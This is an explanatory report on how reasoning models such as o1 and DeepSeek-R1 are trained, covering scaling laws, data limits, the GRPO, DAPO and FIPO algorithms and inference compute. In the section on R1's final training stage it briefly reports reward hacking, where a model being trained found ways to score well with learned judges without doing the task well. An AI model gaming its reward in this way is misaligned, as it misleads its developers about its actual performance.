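# Reasoning models: how they are trained, how much data they need, and whether their fast progress can continue

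## Pretraining, and why developers looked for something else to scale

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing, step by step, before answering. Developers usually build one by pretraining a model on a very large body of text, then improving its problem-solving with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from how its attempts are scored. OpenAI drew wide attention to this method in September 2024 with its model o1, and the other large developers soon released their own reasoning models. Proponents claim that the reinforcement learning stage needs much less data than pretraining and that, because it is new, it can improve very quickly. Both claims compare it with pretraining, so they are hard to judge without some idea of what pretraining does and the resources it requires.

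### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about 0.8 words, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research group Epoch AI. During pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that process each token using the tokens before it and learn how much weight to give each one.

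Researchers measure how good the predictions are by the loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per training token. Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

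### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens and recorded how the loss changed. It fell along a power law. With compute C spent in the best way,

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the details of the tokens. Suppose that a developer has a model with a loss of 3.00 and buys ten times the compute. The new loss is 3.00 × 10^(−0.05), or about 2.67, which is a fall of 11%. Another tenfold purchase brings it to 2.38 and a third to 2.12. The steps get smaller (0.33, 0.29, 0.26) and each one costs ten times as much as the one before. To halve the loss the developer would need 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million times as much.

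Developers kept scaling up pretraining, even though the return seemed poor, for two reasons. First, the curve was regular. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at its upper end, so a developer could forecast a large run from small ones. Second, a small fall in loss can go with a sizeable gain on tasks that people care about. *AI in 2030*, a forecasting report that Epoch AI published in September 2025, puts the recent gain on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, at about 14 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, though models scatter widely around that trend.

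Kaplan and colleagues found that the power law in compute holds only if the model and the dataset both grow. If either stays the same size, returns tail off. They advised developers to use most of any new compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.5 times larger and train on 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and several larger models after it used about the same amount of text.

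Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss as a function of parameters N and tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with the best possible predictions, since nobody can foresee exactly how a sentence will continue. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. If N grows and D does not, the second term shrinks towards zero while the third stays the same, so extra parameters soon barely reduce the loss. The fits imply that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger and about 3.2 times as much text. Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues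 had used the same schedule for the size of the adjustments in every run, whatever its length, which made the shorter runs look worse than necessary.

The test of the new rule was a model of 70 billion parameters, Chinchilla, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale, as Hoffmann and colleagues concede, but other groups have since replicated the finding of equal growth, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-examination of the fits. The rule works out at around 20 tokens per parameter, and the text it calls for adds up quickly:

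| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 21 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 216 trillion |

By this estimate, GPT-3 was trained on about a twelfth of the text that a model of its size should have had. Many developers now go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run. This further increases the demand for text.

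### The stock of human text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their full paper, first posted in 2022 and revised in 2024, starts from Google's index, which has some 250 billion pages containing about 510 trillion tokens of raw text. After removing duplicates, developers can train on perhaps 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance. But a model can still learn from training on the same text several times, which increases the effective stock by a factor of up to about five.

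Training datasets had been growing by about 2.4 times a year, and the largest with a published size, used for Meta's Llama 3, held 15 trillion tokens. The paper projected that, on this trend, developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year, or about a year sooner if they trained small models on extra text. Epoch AI leans towards the early end of that range in its 2025 report, which calls it plausible that general-purpose public text will run out before 2027.

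These dates are uncertain. The 2022 version of the study estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would exhaust it by 2024. The estimate rose after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated collections such as books and papers, and that repeating text during training does little harm. Progress could also continue for a while after the text ran out. A developer with a fixed dataset can keep enlarging the model, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile for up to about a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. Developers can also train on text written by models. *AI in 2030* projects that such synthetic data, along with images and video, will keep large-scale training supplied until 2030. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound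 Scaling* (2026) treats data as a tighter limit than compute and trains a generator to turn existing human text into additional training material.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, put the worry bluntly at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel that the industry has already dug up. According to a news report that Low (2024) reposted, he also said existing data could still take AI further.

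Chips and money also limited pretraining, and in 2024 and 2025 they may have mattered more than the supply of text. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late 2025 article in the magazine Transformer, attributes the pause in ever larger pretraining runs to these two limits. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the magazine that the next hundredfold step beyond GPT-4 would have tied up around half of OpenAI's processors for three months. OpenAI needed those processors to serve its users and run experiments. Developers would have welcomed a way to get better answers with less compute even if text had been unlimited.

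### Two ideas that were already at hand

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an attempt, something scores it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Unlike in next-token prediction, the model has no text to copy, so what it learns depends on its own attempts and their scores.

Developers of language models first used reinforcement learning widely to improve how models responded to requests, rather than how well they reasoned. A pretrained model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question on the web may well be another question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in GPT-3. People compared different outputs for the same request, a second model learned to predict which output they would prefer, and that prediction served as the score.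 This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The resulting InstructGPT models kept GPT-3's architecture, but raters found their outputs more appropriate, and the models followed explicit instructions more reliably. RLHF has weaknesses as a way to teach mathematics, because a rater may prefer a fluent wrong proof, and careful rating is slow and expensive.

Chain-of-thought prompting involved no training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before the question, each with its intermediate steps written out. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reproduces a standard example, about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two more cans. The answer states how many balls he started with, then how many the cans hold, then the total. Given such examples, the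 model writes out steps for the new problem too. With eight examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, and beat a version of GPT-3 that its developers had trained for such problems and paired with a separate checker.

This might help because writing more tokens before the answer lets a model use more computation on a hard problem. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, however hard the problem is. But Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt. PaLM had learned from ordinary text how people set out their steps, and its training had never rewarded it for writing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers.

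### The release of o1

OpenAI combined the two ideas in o1, a model it trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought well. It announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and released an early version, o1-preview, to the public the same day, three months before Sutskever's talk. *Learning to reason with LLMs* compared o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time.

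OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 papers of AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, and that o1 solved 74%. The 12% comes from the announcement's main text and is the figure usually quoted, but an appendix gives GPT-4o 9.3% on pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt. The 9.3% is the better comparison because o1's 74% is also a single-attempt score. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science test, pass@1 rose from 50.6% for GPT-4o to 77.3% for o1, which beat the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited to answer the same questions.

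*AI in 2030* reports a trend of about 14 points on GPQA for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a developer would have needed about 80 times the compute to gain nearly 27 points. This explains the excitement, although the comparison is loose because the trend mixes many kinds of model and OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for thinking time.

The gains were uneven. The GPQA score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. On MMLU, o1 scored less than three points above GPT-4o's 88.0%. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview's answers by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. All of these results come from OpenAI's own tests.

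Pretraining is still necessary. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes occasionally, and a network with random parameters would almost never produce a correct solution to an AIME problem, or even a sentence. Developers therefore apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, and they pay for both stages. Transformer quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that pretraining "isn't dead" and is only on hold while developers collect the easier gains from reasoning.

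Two claims remain. The first is that reasoning models learn from less data. OpenAI called the training "highly data-efficient" in its announcement, but gave no count of problems, tokens or FLOP to support the phrase. It added that the limits on scaling this training differ substantially from those on pretraining. The second claim is that progress may be steep. In the popular version, from 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, reinforcement learning turned models that "could hardly multiply two numbers" into winners of coding competitions by early 2025. That understates how capable the earlier models were, since GPT-4o already solved 60% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the more careful argument that developers had spent so little on the new stage that they could quickly multiply the spending many times over.

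## What a reasoning model is and how it is trained

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. No fixed number of tokens counts as "long", but in practice the chains run from several hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Developers can train such a model by reinforcement learning, or by having it imitate another model that went through reinforcement learning. The claims about data and speed both concern the reinforcement learning stage.

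OpenAI did not publish the algorithm behind o1. The fullest public account of such training is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released with its model R1 in January 2025. Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that September. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, an outside researcher called the model "quite influential".

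### The training loop

Suppose the training set consists of mathematics problems with known answers. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a problem.
2. The current model writes a group of attempts at it, each with its own chain of thought and final answer. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
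4. The training program compares each reward with the average of the group.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of better-than-average attempts become more likely and the tokens of worse-than-average attempts become less likely.
6. The adjusted model goes on to new problems.

For programming problems, the checking program runs the model's code against tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training set because a program cannot easily check them. For every task in the set, the reward depends only on the result, so the model can reach it in any way.

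DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each problem during training. In each round, the training program drew 512 problems, split the resulting 8,192 attempts at random into 16 batches, and adjusted the model once per batch. Training took 10,400 adjustments, or 650 rounds, so the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts in all.

### The GRPO formula

Step 4 follows an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024). It turns the rewards r of a group of G attempts into advantages:

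A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The advantage A_i of attempt i is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages of the two correct attempts add up to the same amount as those of the six wrong ones, with the opposite sign. The program gives every token of an attempt the same advantage.

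The training program then adjusts the parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts:

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

Here ρ is the probability that the model now gives to a token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. It starts at 1. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability raises the total, but only up to a limit. If ε is 0.2, for example, a token in a correct attempt brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. The limit exists because all 8,192 attempts come from one version of the model. Each adjustment moves the model further from that version, and the attempts are good evidence only about models close to it.

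The last term is a penalty, where D measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy and β sets the penalty's weight. DeepSeek used a very small β of 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 adjustments, so the model could change a lot over the whole run. For R1, it also set ε to 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before the limit applies. DeepSeek reports that a lower ε cuts off learning for many tokens and a higher one can make training unstable.

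Before GRPO, developers mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs a second network about as large as the model being trained. This network, the value model, predicts the final reward from a partial attempt. Long chains of thought make this harder because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward, and its main advantage is saving the memory and computation that the second network would need. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on the MATH competition problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning.

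### Which problems teach the model anything

If all 8 attempts are correct, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 8 are wrong. (The standard deviation is then zero too, and the software simply treats the result as zero.) For the cases in between, let p be the share of correct attempts. The formula reduces to +√((1 − p)/p) for a correct attempt and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one:

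| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Rare successes and rare failures both get large pushes. But the total size of the pushes in a group of eight attempts is 5.3 when one attempt is correct, 6.9 when two are and 8 when four are, so the model changes most on problems it solves about half the time.

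A model seldom learns from very hard problems, though attempting them uses compute. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, a group of 16 attempts has only about a 15% chance of containing at least one success. A group of 64 raises that to 47% but takes four times the compute. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the chance for a group of 16 is only 1.6%. Developers therefore need problems that match the model's current ability, and have to replace them with harder ones as it improves.

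A 2025 variant of GRPO called DAPO builds this into the algorithm. It requires each group to contain at least one correct and one incorrect attempt (*Reasoning Curriculum*, 2025), discards the other groups, and draws more problems until it has a full batch. In *FIPO* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model with DAPO on a fixed set of mathematics problems and recorded how much extra drawing this took. The number of batches rose rapidly during the run, which they read as a sign of overfitting, since more and more groups were entirely right or entirely wrong.

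The base model also has to be good enough to succeed sometimes. DeepSeek first tried pure reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to find out how much reinforcement learning alone could improve a model's reasoning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to imitate. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags, and gave it a second reward for keeping to this format.

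During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%. OpenAI's full release of o1 scored 79.2% with a single attempt per problem.

Part of the rise may have come from learning to follow a template and finish an answer, which a base model has not practised, rather than from getting better at mathematics. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat version of the same base model, scored 39.2%, and measured from that score the gain is still nearly 39 points. The gains were largest on the hardest problems. On the easier levels of the MATH problems, R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while on the hardest level it climbed from about 55% to 90%.

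The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek gave no reward for length. GRPO can increase length indirectly. If longer attempts are correct more often, they receive positive advantages more often, and whatever made them long becomes more likely. DeepSeek also counted words that suggest self-checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. In one attempt at an equation that DeepSeek quotes, the model breaks off, writes that this is an "aha moment", and starts again from the beginning.

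DeepSeek presents such behaviour as something the model developed by itself, but a higher limit on the length of attempts may explain some of the surge in the word "wait". DeepSeek doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, at about the same time as the surge, and reports that both the score and the length of attempts jumped as a result.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within the same chain of thought, probably because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions because it had trained only on problems with checkable answers. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

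### The stages added for R1

To fix these faults, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages.

Training began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek took attempts by R1-Zero that had reached the correct answer, had people rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. People then checked the results. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on these examples by ordinary next-token prediction, which is called supervised fine-tuning in this setting.

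The second stage used reinforcement learning, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance on programming problems, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the text more readable.

In the third stage, the model from the second stage wrote several attempts at each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned on the whole collection. According to the training settings in *DeepSeek-R1*, this fine-tuning started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes it as continuing from the second-stage model.

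In the last stage, DeepSeek ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. It scored checkable problems with rule-based rewards, as before, and general requests with models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. It used these judging models only in the final 400 steps because longer use led to reward hacking, where the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

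Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, instructions followed (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
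| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 is hardly better than R1-Zero on AIME and is worse on GPQA. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero 88.1%. So in mathematics and science, pure reinforcement learning had already produced nearly all of R1's ability. The other stages mostly made the model pleasant and obedient. This shows in its score on AlpacaEval, which estimates how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a reference model. Programming is the exception, as it improved greatly in both the second stage and the last.

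### How this differs from related methods

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its steps by changing only the request, whereas a reasoning model does so without being asked. DeepSeek found that worked examples in the prompt consistently lowered R1's performance, and it advises users to just describe the problem.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can use the same loop and even the same formula as reasoning training, but the score comes from a different source. In RLHF, a second model predicts which output people would prefer, while in reasoning training a program checks whether the answer is right. A researcher told Science News for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* that preferences are subjective and therefore an imperfect target for this kind of training. Developers often use both methods on the same model, and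 the last stage of R1's training used both kinds of score.

Fine-tuning on written solutions trains the model to reproduce someone else's text token by token. In the formula, this is like giving every attempt an advantage of +1 when the model wrote none of them. The training includes no negative examples and doesn't show which of the model's own habits lead to wrong answers. DeepSeek also argues that human-written solutions are poor examples of reasoning because they tend to leave out the checking and changes of mind, so it skipped this step in R1-Zero.

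Search means producing many candidate solutions when the model is in use, then choosing among them by a vote or with a separate scoring model. It improves the answer to one question without changing the model. Developers can add it to a reasoning model, as they did when they used voting to raise R1-Zero's score to 86.7%.

DeepSeek also tried search during training. It split answers into parts and explored different continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek capped the number of branches, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The method also relied on a value model to guide each step, and DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough for the process to keep improving.

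### Borderline cases

In early 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, that had not gone through its reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Training one model to imitate the outputs of another is called distillation. The definition of a reasoning model includes these distilled models because they write long chains of thought before they answer.

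Distillation also worked better than reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and the result was about as good as QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. On every test, the version distilled from R1 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled version could copy reasoning that R1, a larger model, had already developed through reinforcement learning. Any estimate of the data or compute a distilled model needs should therefore include what was used to train its teacher.

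A base model can be exposed to step-by-step reasoning in pretraining without becoming a reasoning model. DeepSeek built the pretraining text of V3-Base from web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by models, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that the base model was exposed to a good deal of step-by-step reasoning. These traces were still a small part of the web text, and nothing in the model's training made it work through a problem before answering. The distinction would be less clear if a developer filled a large share of the pretraining text with the output of reasoning models, because that would amount to distillation at an earlier stage.

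Such traces suggest that R1-Zero could have picked up its apparent discoveries from text written by other models. To test this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out. After about 10,000 adjustments, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The base model could not have copied o1's style, though its training data may well have included ordinary solutions written by earlier chatbots. The result also suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can benefit from this training if its pretraining concentrated on mathematics, although the small models in DeepSeek's first experiments did not benefit.

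Some models have a thinking mode that the user can switch off. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3, both from 2025, were early examples. These models count as reasoning models in either mode, because the definition depends on how the developer trained them. With the mode off, they perform more like ordinary chatbots, so comparisons of scores are hard to interpret unless they state the mode. R1 automatically adjusts its reasoning to a limited degree. Its training examples included no chain of thought for trivial messages such as "hello", and it generally writes less on easy problems, though DeepSeek acknowledges that it still overthinks some of them.

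The word "long" excludes the model in *DeepSeekMath*, which hardly anyone would call a reasoning model today. Shao and colleagues trained it on step-by-step solutions with GRPO, the same algorithm used for R1-Zero, and its score on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. But they capped its answers at 1,024 tokens and scored them with a learned model instead of a simple check. R1-Zero's much larger base model, its reliable rewards and its token limit, which was 32 times as high, probably all contributed to the difference between the two models.

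### One score for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In a correct attempt of 10,000 tokens, the step that solved the problem gets +1.73, and so do the commas and the detours that the model later abandoned. In a wrong attempt, 9,000 tokens of sound reasoning may come before a single mistake, and they all get −0.58. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

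The method works anyway because errors of this kind tend to cancel. A comma appears in correct and wrong attempts alike, so over many problems training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it. A step that really helps appears more often in correct attempts, so the increases add up. But the useful signal is mixed with a lot of noise. Earlier work by the Qwen team, which *FIPO* summarises, suggests that reinforcement learning changes only a few decisive tokens. The team compared a model before and after this training and found the same next-token probabilities at more than 98% of positions.

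One remedy is to score each step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that does this by setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. DeepSeek dropped the idea for R1 because it found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Training a model to judge the steps also made reward hacking more likely. PPO's value model is another remedy, with the drawbacks described above.

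FIPO, which the Qwen researchers published in March 2026, uses neither a step judge nor a value model. It estimates a token's importance from what happens to the tokens after it. For each token k, let Δ_k be the logarithm of its current probability minus the logarithm of its probability when the model wrote the attempt. A positive Δ_k means that the latest adjustments have made the token more likely. FIPO adds these changes up from token t onwards, giving less weight to distant tokens:

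F_t = Δ_t + γΔ_(t+1) + γ²Δ_(t+2) + …

The researchers set γ so that a token 32 places ahead counts half as much as the token itself. They then multiply the token's advantage by e^(F_t), but never by less than 1 or more than 1.2. In the earlier example, a token in a correct attempt could receive from +1.73 to +2.08, and a token in a wrong attempt from −0.58 to −0.69. A token counts for more if the model is becoming more likely to produce the text that followed it. Because the multiplier is never below 1, no token gets a smaller reward or a milder penalty than it would under GRPO, although The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* says that tokens leading to a dead end receive less reward.

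The sum also leaves out any token whose probability has risen more than about tenfold. Without this filter, a training run collapsed at around step 70 and the answers suddenly became much shorter.

The researchers compared FIPO with DAPO by using each to train Qwen2.5-32B-Base, which had seen no synthetic chains of thought, on the same public set of mathematics problems. Average pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 50% with DAPO and 56% with FIPO, down from a peak of 58%. On AIME 2025, it was 38% with DAPO and 43% with FIPO. The average chain of thought grew to more than 10,000 tokens with FIPO but levelled off at about 4,000 with DAPO. Models trained with DAPO usually stopped at the first answer they reached. The model trained with FIPO went on to check its result by a second method, such as solving an algebra problem again with geometry, and late in training it repeated whole derivations.

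This improvement is modest, and the evidence for it is narrow. Each year's two AIME exams contain 30 problems in total, so 6 points is about two problems. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by only 3 to 4 points. The team also doubled DAPO's standard batch size to make training more stable, which may explain part of the gain. FIPO's model writes more than twice as much per answer, so some of its advantage may come from thinking longer rather than from better-placed credit. The researchers note that they tested only mathematics, on one dataset, and do not expect the gains to carry over to programming. They also acknowledge that distillation from a larger model still works better, because the teacher's text gives the learner something to imitate at every token.

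### What has changed since R1

*FIPO* keeps R1-Zero's basic training loop, including its 16 attempts per problem and 8,192 attempts per round. Most of the changes come from DAPO and address weaknesses in GRPO that appeared after many groups had tried it on long chains of thought.

| | R1-Zero, January 2025 | FIPO, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B-Base, 32 billion |
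| Adjustments per round | 16 | 8 |
| Penalty for drifting from a reference copy | small | none |
| Groups that are all right or all wrong | no rule described | replaced |
| Maximum length in tokens | 32,768, later 65,536 | 20,480, with a penalty above 16,384 |
| Credit within an attempt | equal for every token | up to 20% extra for some tokens |

Researchers dropped the drift penalty to let the model explore more freely. *Reasoning Curriculum* gives this reason both for dropping the penalty and for leaving out the format reward, so that the model is rewarded only for correctness.

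DAPO also sets different limits on how far a token's probability can rise and fall. With a single limit of 20%, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% in one round, so unusual ideas become more likely only slowly and common ones soon dominate. The attempts in a group then grow more alike, leaving little to compare. A higher upper limit counteracts this.

DAPO also changes how the loss is averaged. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, then over the attempts. Each token in a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalized only a tenth as much as a token in a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens, so training does less to discourage long wrong attempts. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group at once, which gives every token the same weight.

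These methods come from published research, but the companies with the strongest models keep most of their training methods secret. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics is also a small experiment by the standards of 2026. R1 had obvious room for improvement. It could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because the tests took so long to run that they slowed down training, and R1's scores on those tasks were not much better than DeepSeek-V3's.

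## Longer thinking at the time of use

A developer can seek better answers by training its model further or by having the finished model do more work on each question. It pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use. Doing more work on each question takes more inference compute, the computing power a model needs to produce an answer, which adds to the cost of every answer.

Longer answers quickly increase the compute used for inference. R1 uses about two FLOP per token for each of its 37 billion active parameters, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Pretraining its base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as generating about 4.4 billion such answers. With answers of 500 tokens, it would take about 89 billion to match the compute used for pretraining.

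### o1's two curves

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two scatter plots of the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for answering. In both, accuracy rises with compute, and the points lie close to a straight line.

The compute axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute. A straight line on such a plot means

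score = a + b · log₁₀(C)

where C is the compute and b is the number of points gained for every tenfold increase. This is log-linear growth. If b is 30 and a model scores 20% with one unit of compute, it will score 50% with 10 units and 80% with 100. The first gain of 30 points costs 9 extra units and the next costs 90.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a 2025 paper from the University of Oxford, measured the plots and concluded that each axis covers a hundredfold increase. A version that OpenAI released later, with relative numbers on the axes, confirms this. His readings are approximate:

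| | Score over a hundredfold increase | Points per tenfold increase | Compute needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 33% to 66% | about 17 | 10,000 times as much |
| Inference | 20% to 80% | about 30 | 100 times as much |

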